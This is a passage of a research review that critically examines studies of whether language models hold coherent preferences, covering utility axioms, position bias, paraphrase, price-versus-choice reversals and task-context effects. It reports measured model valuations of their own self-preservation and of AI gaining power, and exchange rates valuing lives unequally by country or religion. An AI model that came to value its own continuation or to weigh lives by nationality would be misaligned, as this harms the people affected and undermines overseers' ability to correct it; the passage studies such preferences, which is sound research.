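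GLM-4.5 Base, which has had no training as an assistant, passed on only 10.1% of curves, and the researchers take this as support for the view that base models contain many possible personas. However, they scored this model by its next-token probabilities, so its win rates can take any value and a dip of a thousandth counts as a failure. A dip that small would not show up in the other models' win rates. In the base model, 99% of ladders passed the held-out test, though its AUC was the lowest of all the models at 0.794. It may well be less coherent than the assistants, but its pass rate on curves doesn't measure by how much.

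In the paper's breakdown by subject, 89% of curves about life and species passed for models with reasoning, against 39% for personal freedom and 43% for religion. Reasoning made a large difference for life and species and hardly any for the other two. The researchers infer that models reproduce contradictions in their training text, arguing that imprecision alone would affect all subjects equally. This doesn't follow, because imprecision causes more failures where the steps are close together or the alternatives are closely matched. The comparison also rests on only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion.

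### Reasoning and the axioms of utility

Reasoning looks more reliable in tests with money and probabilities. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, checked several families of models against the four axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern used to derive expected utility. The tests work as follows:

- Completeness: the model must choose the same option when the researchers swap the order.
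- Transitivity: the model must not form a cycle over three options, such as telling a lie that saves a life, staying silent while someone dies, and telling a truth that leads to a death.
- Continuity: the model chooses between a certain $20 and a gamble that pays $30 or $10. As the chance of $30 rises from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, it should switch to the gamble once and not switch back.
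- Independence: mixing both options with the same third lottery must not reverse the model's choice.

Models that reasoned before answering complied more often across model families and sizes. Tak and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in Qwen3, which rules out most other differences between the models. In a separate set of gambles, Qwen3 with reasoning on moved sharply from the safe option to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. Models without reasoning often responded only weakly to the difference in value.

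However, the prompts for the continuity and independence tests tell the model to maximize its monetary gain. The model then only has to compute expected values correctly, so it is unsurprising that writing out the steps helps. These tests measure whether a model can apply a given ordering, not whether it has one of its own. The completeness and transitivity tests are more informative because their prompts usually leave the goal open.

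Tak and colleagues also found that reasoning models tend to maximize expected value without being told to. This suggests that reasoning might make models more coherent by leading them to settle on an explicit rule, such as taking the higher expected value, and apply it every time. If so, reasoning would help less on subjects with no obvious rule, such as religion or personal freedom. The ladder results fit this idea, but too few ladders cover those subjects to confirm it.

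The final answer also does not always follow from the reasoning. When Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3 a choice between $20 and $30, it wrote at length about whether an AI can prefer anything, concluded that it should respond "Indifferent", and then chose $30.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) reviews similar tests. In one, GPT-3.5 divided budgets between two goods at varying prices, and its choices were almost perfectly consistent with maximizing some utility function, more so than people's choices in comparable experiments. GPT-3.5 predates reasoning models, so scale and reasoning may have little left to improve on simple numerical tasks. In forecasting, however, even models with extended reasoning assign inconsistent probabilities to logically related events. Andrews also advises testing coherence within one fixed role, because it isn't obvious that a model's answers in different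 roles should agree.

### Adding an irrelevant option

The weakest result in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* concerns the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Adding a third portfolio that is clearly worse than both A and B should not change the odds of choosing A over B, but it often did. The paper's index equals 1 when the odds don't change, and it ranged from 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15.

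These scores fall with size in all three pairs of models in the table above, but that doesn't necessarily mean larger models are less coherent. The index measures the change in log-odds, and a decisive model has larger log-odds to begin with. As a rough correction, we can convert each average score into a change in log-odds and divide it by the model's sensitivity to utility. The extra option then shifts Llama 3.1 8B by the equivalent of about 4.1 percentage points of return, and the 70B version by 3.0. The figures are 2.4 and 2.6 for the two Qwen models, and 6.6 and 1.8 for the two Gemma models. On this measure the larger models aren't generally less coherent, and the larger Gemma model shifts less than the smaller one.

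A single ordering with independent noise can't produce these shifts, at least when the added portfolio is so bad that it is almost never chosen. A mixture of orderings can't either, if every ordering ranks that portfolio last, because the orderings that put A first would still do so. So the menu seems to affect how the model values A and B. The models with the largest shifts also tended to be the most sensitive to an option's position, so some of the effect may come from the layout of the question.

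### Which kinds of coherence improve

The best-supported effect of scale is that larger models are more decisive. This appears across the 23 models in *Utility Engineering* and in all three pairs of models that chose portfolios. A single utility scale also predicts the choices of more capable models better, and their preferences contain fewer cycles, but greater decisiveness alone could explain much of this. Larger GPT-5.4 models are also better at ranking versions of the same outcome.

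Reasoning clearly improves choices when the model can calculate the answer. It also raised most models' scores on the ladders, but by very different amounts. Nobody has shown that either scale or reasoning reliably keeps a model's valuations stable when an option is compared with a different alternative or when another option is added to the menu. The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, from early 2026, and stronger models may behave differently.

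If models do become steadily more decisive, random error will account for less of their inconsistency. A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt but contradicts itself across prompts must be responding to some difference between them.

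## Effects of option order, wording and answer format

Swapping the two options or paraphrasing the question doesn't change the meaning, so it shouldn't change which option a model picks. Asking for a price instead of a choice is a larger change, but a model with one ordering should still rank the same item first. If the answers do change, the cause could be random error, a fixed bias on top of a stable ordering, or a different ordering.

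### Always answering "A"

Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would prefer to receive a sum of money or a car, presenting the options in both orders. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. Position decided the answer only at $3,000, where GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders. Taken alone, the $3,000 result would suggest that the model has no preferences and just picks the first option.

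They conclude that always picking "A" is a way to express indifference when the prompt allows no other, so they count pairs where a model does this as ties. The letter varies between models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, strongly favours "B" on close pairs. Across a wide range of models, the fitted utilities predicted held-out choices markedly better when choices were averaged over both orders.

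The car example does show that a model can have an order effect on one pair and still have clear preferences on others. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000. Suppose instead that the model has a preference and also a constant push towards whichever option comes first. In a one-scale logistic model,

P(first option wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(x + β))),

where x is how much the model prefers the first option to the second and β is the push, both in log-odds. If GPT-4o mildly prefers the car, with x = 1, it would choose the car 73% of the time without any push. With a push of 4, it chooses the car 99% of the time when the car comes first and 5% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, and the researcher records near-indifference.

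A large enough sum of money would still overcome the push, so all six answers in the example are consistent with this account too. The better fit after averaging doesn't show which account is correct either, because averaging cancels the direction of the push whether or not the model is indifferent.

### How a fixed bias can pass for noise

*OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a language model judges which of two responses is better, averaging over both orders removes its lean towards one position but also makes it look less sensitive to quality than it is. For close comparisons, the fitted sensitivity is about 1 − D² times its true value, where D is the share of first-option choices minus the share of second-option choices when the responses are equally good. A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so its fitted sensitivity is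 about 36% of the true value.

Liu and colleagues tested this on real judges by fitting sensitivities with and without a term for position. The shrinkage closely followed the formula across the 15 judges for which they could calculate it. Including position also lowered held-out log loss by 14–23% across four datasets. A model fitted without that term treats position bias as noise, even though it is regular.

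Some of the apparent gain in decisiveness in larger models could come from a weaker position bias rather than stronger preferences between outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues measured decisiveness after averaging over both option orders, and they report that order effects become rarer as models grow.

A constant push can't explain cycles in majorities averaged over both orders, however. After averaging, the win probability is above one half exactly when x is positive, however large the push is. This holds even if the push differs between pairs, as long as it is the same in both orders of each pair. Chawla and colleagues presented every pair in both orders, so this kind of bias doesn't explain the runaway-car cycle. A push that varies between pairs could still distort the sizes of the majorities, which matters for any test that relies on those sizes.

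Some order effects seem to vary in direction from one pair to another. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) tested the JEV system on pairwise comparisons from political science. Reversing the order changed the winner in 8.8% of pairs in one study and 8.5% in another. Repeating identical requests changed the winner only 1.4% of the time, so most of these flips weren't sampling noise. In the first study the system tended to favour the second option, but in the other it favoured neither position much on average, so the flips there probably went both ways. The scores from the two orders still correlated at 0.982.

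Averaging also hides which pairs are affected. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, therefore separately lists the pairs whose verdict changes with the order and treats them as comparisons that the judge can't resolve.

### Offering a neutral answer

Letting the model say it has no preference tests indifference more directly. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries. It compared every pair of countries in both directions, once on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way and once on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o ranked some countries above others on the four-point scale, but chose "No preference" in every comparison on the five-point scale.

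Khan and colleagues conclude from this that the forced choice produces the ranking. But if GPT-4o were indifferent and therefore always picked the first option, averaging over both directions would give all the countries equal scores, and it didn't. The four-point answers contain some lean that the neutral option hides. GPT-4o may choose the neutral option when its lean is weak. Or training may have taught it to answer that all lives are equal whenever that answer is available, which it isn't in the forced format. Under the second explanation, the two formats would elicit different orderings, one of which ranks all the countries equally.

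Neutral answers are common on other subjects too. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Between 48.2% and 100% of each model's answers were neutral. Leaving these answers out made the rankings agree better with the models' forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. This suggests that forcing a choice between abstract values adds a good deal of noise.

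However, Mahajan and colleagues count "Depends" as neutral, although it doesn't mean the same as "Equal Preference". A model whose ranking of privacy and truthfulness changes with the situation could correctly answer "Depends" without being indifferent in any one situation. "Depends" answers therefore fit several context-dependent orderings at least as well as they fit indifference.

Letting models decline to choose doesn't always change the results. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) added "Prefer not to answer" to questions about social bias, and this rarely shifted a model's preferences by more than five percentage points. The models used the option, but their remaining choices were much the same as before. The option may have had less effect than Khan and colleagues' midpoint because choosing it is a refusal, not a statement that the two sides are equal.

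### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether utilities survive several kinds of surface change, using GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini:

- They translated the questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered capitals, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for example as "Which of these choices would you select?"
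- They replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2.
- They placed the question after long logs from software-repair tasks.

They fitted a new scale for each version, then correlated its full list of mean utilities with the list from every other version. The correlations were high in all five checks, and far higher than those for randomly generated utilities. They also followed seven outcomes through ten stages of a software log and found very little drift.

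These results rule out the idea that each wording produces a completely new ranking. But a correlation over a long and varied list is not sensitive to local changes, because the big differences dominate it. For the earlier chooser, which has six equal tiers and no order within them, the old and new rankings would still correlate at 0.97 if rewording the question completely reshuffled every tier. Yet about half of the pairs within each tier would have swapped, which is about 8% of all pairs. The random baseline doesn't help detect such changes, since it shows only that unrelated rankings don't correlate.

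The rewording could also change the distances between options on the scale without changing their order. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) inferred from models' hotel choices how much they would pay for features such as a view or a higher floor, and repeated this with three paraphrases. Llama's dollar values were the least robust, particularly for the view and the floor. GPT-4o's were also slightly unstable, and in one run its value for a higher floor was close to zero.

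Paraphrase seems to have a modest effect compared with larger changes of context. When Trhlik and colleagues tested for shifts in individual choices, 10% of their tests were significant for paraphrase, compared with 37% for a change of task.

### Is a reworded outcome the same outcome?

The exchange rates between lives in different countries have been harder to reproduce under new wording. A critic of *Utility Engineering* reran that experiment with the released code and changed only the descriptions of the options. The original prompt might offer a choice between saving 600 people of one group from terminal illness and saving 500 of another. In the critic's version, each option also said that the people in the other option would die.

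The critic found that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life at about 6.2 American lives with the original wording and 1.7 with the new wording. Its value for one atheist life fell from 5.9 to 1.4 Christian lives. But it still ranked Nigerian lives above Japanese lives and Japanese lives above American lives, and it still ranked Muslim lives above atheist lives and atheist lives above Christian lives.

The critic argued that the new wording only states what the paper had assumed the question meant. If so, the rates change under paraphrase. The paper's first author replied that the model evaluates the original outcomes as pieces of news, against an assumed baseline. On this view, stating that the other group dies describes a different state of the world, so there's no reason to expect the same utilities.

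The critic answered that in that case the rates don't measure the value of a life, because news can imply other things about the world. News that an American was saved from malaria, for instance, suggests that malaria has become more common in the United States, so it may be less welcome than the same news from Nigeria. The author thought this didn't apply to terminal illness, which occurs everywhere. The author also pointed to a version of the prompt with the phrase "who would otherwise die", which already makes the choice exclusive. The critic then asked why spelling out the exclusivity had reduced the gaps so much.

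The dispute weakens the case for the exchange rates whichever side is right. If the two prompts mean the same thing, a paraphrase can remove most of the gap between countries. If they don't, the original rates describe reactions to news, and presenting them as trade-offs between lives is misleading. But the critic's results don't point to a second ordering, because the groups stayed in the same order. The first author conceded that the models don't have a single utility function, and said that letting them reason first brings the exchange rates much closer to 1.

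In the same exchange, the critic described repeatedly asking GPT-4o-mini an identical question about receiving $30 or saving a life. The answers sometimes split about 60 to 40 for the money and sometimes about 90 to 10 for the life, and each split tended to persist for several calls. When the first author tried the question, the model consistently chose to save the life. If the critic's observation is right, the cause may lie in how OpenAI's servers run the model. An analyst fitting several orderings to such data could easily mistake a technical fault for two sets of values.

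### Ratings, refusals and sequences of tasks

Changing the form of the answer has larger effects. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite job cover letters in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Five models then either compared the two versions or rated each one separately. The two methods gave significantly different results, at the 1% level, on three of six cultural dimensions, by up to 0.168 on a scale from −1 to 1. Separate ratings clustered more tightly around neutral. Asking for reasons before the rating had a larger effect, shifting the results on one dimension by 0.770.

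Another experiment offered GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 pairs of tasks from a list of twelve, which included writing a poem, designing a water filter, planning the sabotage of nuclear plants, "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". The models answered either in free text or in a structured format that forced a choice. The experimenter fitted a Bradley–Terry scale to each set of answers and fixed "Do nothing" at zero.

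Every task's rating had the same sign in both formats, so the same tasks beat doing nothing in each, but the ratings often differed substantially in size. If the models chose more decisively in one format, that could explain some of the difference, but only the part that scales all the ratings by the same factor. Refusals also contributed, because both models often declined in free text to choose between two tasks they disfavoured, which left little data on those pairs.

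The experimenter then offered sequences of two tasks. A sequence's rating correlated with the sum of its tasks' ratings, but there were clear exceptions. Haiku ranked "Do nothing" below many single tasks and above sequences of those same tasks. These rankings don't contradict each other, because an ordering doesn't require ratings to add up. For example, someone who enjoys writing one poem may reasonably prefer a rest to writing two.

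### Stated prices against offers

Asking for prices allows a stricter comparison because the answers to two different questions are both in dollars. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a short description of a user's priorities, such as keeping the fare low, and asked for the most the user would pay for an item. They also showed the models two items with listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

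The answers should be consistent with each other. Suppose a model values a slow flight at $400 and a fast one at $500, and the listed prices are $360 and $520. The slow flight is then a gain of $40 and the fast one a loss of $20, so the fast flight's price would have to fall by $60 to make the two equally attractive. If the model's average answer over many calls differs from $60, it contradicts the two valuations.

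Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, 15 times each, and looked for the set of item values that best fitted all the average answers. Averaging repeated answers reduces sampling noise but doesn't remove persistent disagreement between questions, which their tests are designed to detect. They divided the questions into nine groups, by type of item and user description. Five of the six models failed the test in all nine groups, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed it in four. The typical error was 1.6–6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments but 18.9–44.9% for hotels, where the study used only three rooms, rated from half a star to five stars.

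They also compared the two kinds of question directly on 48 pairs of offers. Chance alone would produce a significant disagreement in about 5% of the pairs, but the actual figure ranged from 41.7% for Qwen to 87.5% for Llama 3.3 70B. The two methods showed clearly opposite preferences in only one to six of the 48 pairs, depending on the model, so most of the inconsistency was in the amounts of money rather than in which offer was preferred.

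Some of the inconsistency also appeared within a single format. Ford and colleagues split four large differences, such as a longer flight or a bigger apartment, into chains of small steps and added up the answers. The total should equal the answer to a single question about the whole difference. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average gap was 8.3% of the price with two steps and 36.2% with sixteen. Both figures come from the same kind of question, so the most likely cause is a bias in judging small differences that adds up over the steps.

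The tests assume that a dollar is worth the same to the user at any price, which could be false for someone on a tight budget. They also concern a described user's preferences, not what the model chooses for itself. Even so, the results fit a roughly stable ordering with biased pricing better than they fit a different ordering for each format.

### Choosing the safer gamble and pricing the riskier one higher

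Gambles produce a more serious conflict. People often choose an 80% chance of $10 over a 20% chance of $40 but put a higher price on the second, riskier gamble, although both are worth $8 on average. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) traces the study of such preference reversals to Lichtenstein and Slovic's 1971 work, which Grether and Plott popularized in economics in 1979.

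A preregistered experiment looked for the same pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, some nearly equal in expected value and others modestly favouring one side. In separate calls, each model chose between the gambles and stated a selling price for each. If c is the share of choices for the safer gamble, and q is the probability that it gets the higher price (counting ties as half), the rate of inconsistency is

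c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q.

At the lowest reasoning settings, the average reversal rate was 48.4%, of which 38.9 points were classic reversals and 9.5 points were the opposite kind. At the highest settings, it was 30.7%, with 25.4 points from classic reversals and 5.3 from the opposite kind. The rate was low on control pairs in which one gamble was simply better, so the models could handle gambles in general.

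Random error alone doesn't easily produce a consistent reversal between choices and prices. If a single ordering drives both tasks and ranks the safer gamble higher, that gamble should win most choices and usually get the higher price. This should hold even if pricing produces more errors than choosing, as long as the errors don't favour one gamble. More samples would then make both majorities clearer. But if most choices favour the safer gamble and most prices favour the riskier one, more samples will confirm the conflict rather than remove it.

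A mixture of orderings with fixed weights doesn't explain this either. Each ordering ranks one of the two gambles higher, so the safer gamble should rank higher equally often in both tasks. The reversal implies that the question format affects which procedure or ordering the models use. They may give more weight to the probability of winning when they choose, and more to the payoff when they set a price, because prices and payoffs are both in dollars. They may also have learned the human pattern from text about the original experiments.

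The averages don't quite prove that the models reverse their rankings in this strict sense. If a model always chose the safer gamble but priced both at their identical expected value, the formula would count it as 50% inconsistent, even though it never priced the riskier gamble higher. Such a model would still be using a different rule for each task. Establishing a full reversal would require counting the pairs in which most choices favor one gamble and most prices favor the other.

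The conflict matters wherever a company uses one model both to choose between options and to price them. For example, if a model recommends which sales lead to call first and also prices each lead, its recommendations and prices could imply opposite rankings. Collecting more answers of either kind wouldn't reconcile them.

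## Effects of the task in which a choice is embedded

People rarely ask a language model about its preferences in isolation. More often, the model has to make a choice during a larger task, such as saying which of two countries is better while writing an article. Trhlik and colleagues collected over 1.2 million choices to test whether the task changes what a model chooses.

Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each made choices in five task contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a vlog script and a neutral prompt that contained only the question. A line before the options set the task, for example "You are writing a reddit post." A line after them told the model to reason within that task. The model then wrote up to 768 tokens and ended with its choice. The prompts never assigned the model a character, although the vlog script made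 it speak in the first person.

In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on four subjective traits (better vibes, more beautiful people, cooler people and a more interesting culture), as well as on democracy and life expectancy. They compared every pair of countries 20 times in each order, in every context. In the other experiment, the models compared 50 outcomes taken mostly from the list in *Utility Engineering*, with ten repeats in each order. The researchers then fitted a separate Thurstonian scale for each context.

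### Country rankings

For each model and trait, Trhlik and colleagues compared the contexts two at a time using the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which checks whether the winner depends on the context when the pair of countries is held fixed. They left out answers that changed when they reversed the order of the countries. Of the 300 comparisons, 111 (37%) were significant at the 5% level.

The rate was also 37% for Llama 3.3 70B alone (22 of 60), the model on which the researchers ran two control experiments. Changing the temperature gave significant differences in 8 of 150 comparisons, or 5%, which is the rate expected by chance at the 5% significance threshold. The 10% rate for paraphrase comes from only 3 of 30 comparisons and could also be due to chance, since 30 independent tests with no real effect would produce three or more significant results about one time in five.

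A more sensitive test suggests that paraphrase does have a small effect. It compares each country's rank across the repeats and corrects for the number of tests. Paraphrase moved 9% of the country ranks tested, and a change of task moved 36%. The context effect also appeared in the controls, in 31 of 60 comparisons with the paraphrased prompts and in 25 to 31 at temperatures from 0.2 to 0.8.

These percentages count detectable differences, however small. Claude's answers about life expectancy differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of contexts. For 104 of the 105 pairs of countries, every answer that passed the order check named the same country in all five contexts, so the six significant results must all come from the remaining pair, Saudi Arabia and the United States, whose life expectancies are nearly equal. The test can also miss real changes, because it adds up shifts across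 pairs of countries, and shifts in opposite directions cancel.

In Llama 3.3 70B's ranking of 15 countries on subjective traits, changing the task moved a country by about one place on average and by six places at most. Paraphrasing moved countries by about a third of a place.

### A shared direction

The shifts also have a pattern. Kerche, Zook and Graham had earlier put 20.3 million geographic comparisons to GPT-4o-mini and concluded that it systematically favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues measured this bias as the number of places by which Northern countries outrank Southern ones on average. The largest possible gap is 7.5. For Llama 3.3 70B on subjective traits, the gaps were:

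| Task context | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.68 | 2.41 |
| News article | 2.61 | 2.75 |
| Reddit post | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| School essay | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Vlog script | 0.67 | 1.00 |

All five models leaned further South than their own average when writing a vlog script, and further North with the neutral prompt. If the directions were random and the contexts independent, two of the five contexts would produce unanimous shifts only about 3% of the time. This is decent evidence, though five models is a small sample. The repeats on Llama 3.3 70B are stronger evidence that the vlog effect is real in that model, because the vlog script had the smallest Northern lean at every temperature and in both wordings. When the model had to answer without reasoning, its lean was also smaller in the vlog context (2.38) than in the neutral one (3.35).

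The direction of the overall bias depends on the model. Mistral, Qwen and Claude lean South on subjective traits. An audit that asks a single model bare questions therefore measures one point in a range, which for these five models is near the Northern end.

The neutral prompt also isn't a neutral baseline for reasoning style or consistency. Without a task, the models reasoned in a formal style similar to that of the news articles and school essays, but hedged more than in any other context. All five also gave their most consistent answers with the neutral prompt. With it, 92% of Claude's answers stayed the same when the order of the countries changed, compared with 72% when it was writing a Reddit post.

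### Fifty outcomes

In the utility experiment, the overall ranking of the 50 outcomes changed little between contexts, with an average pairwise rank correlation of 0.96. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. As with paraphrase, a high correlation over such a varied list can coexist with many local changes. The 60.8% figure is also inclusive, since each outcome was compared across ten pairs of contexts and one significant change was enough to count it. Of all the individual comparisons, 21.9% were significant.

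| Type of outcome | Average places moved | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Animals saved | 3.1 | 34% |
| Human lives by region | 2.9 | 24% |
| The model's self-preservation | 2.7 | 22% |
| Powers gained by AI | 2.7 | 19% |
| Money gained or owed | 2.1 | 20% |
| World events | 1.4 | 7% |

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that context matters most for subjects with the least objective basis for a ranking. They point out that safety researchers care most about these subjects, which include trade-offs between lives.

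The spacing of utilities could explain much of the same pattern. Each outcome about human life is one death averted or one year of healthy life added in one of seven regions, so their utilities are probably close together and a small shift can change several ranks. World events range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, with little in between, as the researchers acknowledge. Separating the two explanations would require comparing subjective and objective outcomes with equally close utilities.

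The result for self-preservation rests on only four outcomes. Three of the five models ranked these four in the same order in every context, although the four outcomes moved relative to the rest of the list. Mistral's lowest correlation between contexts was 0.40, but with four items this means only that one outcome moved past two others.

Claude is an exception to the general pattern. Its least stable subject was money, where 51% of comparisons were significant, even though owing $1 is plainly better than owing $100 million. The main cause was the Reddit post, in which Claude ranked debts higher than it did elsewhere and was more favourable to a housing crash.

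Reddit was the most unusual context for the other models too. Ranks changed 39% more between pairs of contexts that included Reddit than between pairs that didn't. The article, essay and vlog script differed from one another by about two places per outcome, and the neutral prompt differed from those three by 2.2 to 2.6 places. Reddit differed from every other context by 2.8 to 3.5 places. The researchers didn't repeat the paraphrase test on these outcomes, so part of each figure may be sampling error that a reworded prompt would also produce.

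### Why random error is not enough

Claude was the most sensitive to context and Llama 3.1 8B the least, as measured by the number of significant results. On the country questions, 33 of Claude's 60 comparisons were significant, compared with 15 for Llama. On the 50 outcomes, 33% of Claude's comparisons and 12% of Llama's were significant.

The outcomes moved by an average of 2.6 places for Claude and 2.7 for Llama. Claude's shifts show up reliably when its choices are resampled, but most of Llama's can't be told apart from sampling error because its answers vary more within each context.

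The shifts in preference fit several context-dependent orderings better than a single ordering with random error. If random error caused the shifts, they should be smaller in more consistent models, and few of the remaining ones should be significant. Claude's shifts are as large as Llama's and much more often significant. Context may still affect Llama's preferences just as much, because noise in its choices could keep equally large effects from reaching significance.

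Context could also change how noisy the answers are without changing the ordering. Claude's lower consistency when writing for Reddit suggests that this happens. But in a single-ordering model with equal noise for every item, extra noise only moves the win probabilities towards one half. It doesn't change which item in a pair wins more often, so it can't explain a reliable reversal.

One reversal in Claude's fitted rankings matters for safety. When Claude was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI from replicating and modifying itself above preventing one human death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions when writing the vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

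### The 2.47-fold shift in exchange rates

Trhlik and colleagues also report that "exchange rates" between outcomes shift by a factor of 2.47 between contexts. They set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's, ignoring signs. For each pair of outcomes, they then divided the largest of the five ratios by the smallest. The 2.47 figure is the average of the five models' medians, which included 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.68 for Claude. It overstates the typical difference between two contexts, which was a factor of 1.55, because it compares the two most extreme contexts for each pair.

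Ratios have the advantage of staying the same when a context makes a model more decisive and scales all its utilities equally. But they are unstable when a utility is near zero. Suppose a model assigns a utility of 2 to saving 100 elephants in two contexts, but assigns saving 100 bees 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. The ratio falls threefold, from 20 to about 6.7, although the utility of saving the bees has changed by only a tenth of the distance between "no change" and saving the elephants.

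The ratios also change when the zero point moves. If "no change" becomes less attractive by one unit while everything else stays the same, outcomes at 1 and 2 become outcomes at 2 and 3, so their ratio drops from 2 to 1.5. This may have affected Mistral, which strongly disfavoured the status quo when writing for Reddit. The ratio shifted by a factor of more than 36 for a tenth of its pairs, and by more than 155 for a twentieth. Utilities close to zero in some context are a more likely cause of such extreme shifts than a 155-fold change in what Mistral values.

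These ratios also differ from the exchange rates in *Utility Engineering*, which compare numbers of lives saved. The outcomes here always involve one death or one year of life, so they don't show how utility grows with numbers.

The two measures can differ greatly in either direction. On the logarithmic scale described earlier, a gap of half a unit of utility can mean an exchange rate of ten to one. If saving one person has a utility of 2.5 in one region and 2 in another, the ratio of utilities is only 1.25. If both regions have a utility of 2.5 in another context, the ratio of utilities changes by a factor of 1.25 and the exchange rate in lives changes by a factor of ten.

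The same problem affects the claim that the monetary equivalent of a human life can nearly double between contexts. The claim is based on dividing the utility of a life by the utility of $1 million or $100 million. A real monetary equivalent would be the sum of money that the model values as much as the life. The experiment could estimate that sum because its list includes gifts from $1 to $100 million.

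The rank changes don't depend on the zero point, so they are better evidence that context matters.

### One ordering per task, or fewer?

If each task selects an ordering, choices within a single context should be transitive apart from errors. Trhlik and colleagues didn't test this. The fitted scales can't show whether the choices are transitive, because they would produce a ranking even from cyclic choices.

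Their appendices report the margins between countries only in pooled form. One set combines all six traits within each context, and the other combines all five contexts for each trait. Pooling consistent orderings can produce a cycle (the voting paradox), so a cycle in these figures wouldn't show that any single context lacks an ordering. The researchers mention that the margins among the United States, Nigeria and Peru may be inconsistent with one another, and they attribute this to noise without testing that explanation.

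Almost none of Claude's life expectancy answers changed with the context, so they can be checked for a single consistent ordering. They form one from Japan at the top to Nigeria at the bottom, with only the United States and Saudi Arabia unsettled. But these answers reflect knowledge of the facts. The same test would be more interesting for the subjective traits and the outcomes, and anyone could run it because the researchers have released every vote.

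They also didn't test whether the five contexts reduce to two or three orderings. For the 50 outcomes, the article, essay and vlog script are fairly close together, while Reddit and the neutral prompt differ more. For bias between North and South, the vlog script differs most from the others, at least in Llama 3.3 70B. If each task activated one complete set of values, we might expect the same contexts to resemble each other in both experiments. The difference suggests that the effect of the task is more piecemeal, although orderings of countries and of outcomes needn't change together.

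A context might also change how often a model uses each ordering instead of selecting a single one. For example, a model with one ordering that favours the North and another that favours the South might use the Northern one in 70% of its neutral answers and 45% of its vlog answers. Its average ranking would then shift between the contexts even though both orderings stayed the same. Distinguishing this from a separate ordering for each task would require looking at how the choices vary within each context, not just at average ranks.

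### Preferences or the demands of the text

A model's choices in these experiments may change with the task even if its preferences don't. A model writing a Reddit post may pick the country it predicts such a post would favour, or the one that makes the post more entertaining. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects, but they argue that the choices depend on context either way.

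That is true, and it is enough to predict what the model will write. But it doesn't show that the model has several sets of values, because a model with a single preference ordering and good knowledge of genres could make the same choices.

The models adapt their writing to the genre. They use five to ten times as many contractions in vlog scripts and Reddit posts as in answers to the neutral prompt. They usually announce a winner a little over halfway through news articles, but typically wait until the final third of vlog scripts and neutral answers. Some of this adaptation probably affects the choice itself. Context also affected some comparisons of democracy, and a difference in values is a less natural explanation for those.

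In a partial test of the writing's effect, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen were given the same opening line but had to answer immediately, without the writing. Qwen's median shift in utility ratios fell from 2.33 to 1.36, and its share of significant rank changes fell from 29.4% to 18.8%. (The paper compares the 1.36 with 2.47, the average of all five models.) Llama's country bias varied less between contexts, but more of its comparisons were significant (41 of 60, up from 22), probably because its answers were more consistent.

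So part of the effect seems to come from composing the text, but mentioning the task is enough to produce some of it. Genre could still explain both parts, because a model's choice can reflect what a Reddit post requires even when the model doesn't write one. A better test would have the model write the post or script and then make a separate decision that the audience never sees, such as how to divide a donation between the two countries. If writing the vlog script still moved that decision towards the South, genre would be a much weaker explanation.

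### Principles activated by a scenario

Gu, Wang and Han (2025) propose in *Alignment Revisited* that such shifts occur because a model infers a guiding principle, such as maximizing the number of lives saved or never actively harming anyone, from the details of a concrete scenario. On this account, a small change in the details can activate a different principle and so reverse the choice. Each principle would correspond to an ordering, and the scenario would determine which one applies.

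To test this, they compare what a model says in general with what it chooses in particular cases. They asked 23 general questions in ten paraphrases each, and took the share of answers favouring principle A as its stated probability, Pr(A). They then gave the model related scenarios and recorded how often it chose the option that A recommends, Pr(A | context). The deviation is

D = |Pr(A | context) − Pr(A)|.

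The average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4.1 deviated most on questions about reciprocity, at 0.617. Gu and colleagues left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet because it stayed neutral on 84% of the general questions, although it did make choices in the scenarios.

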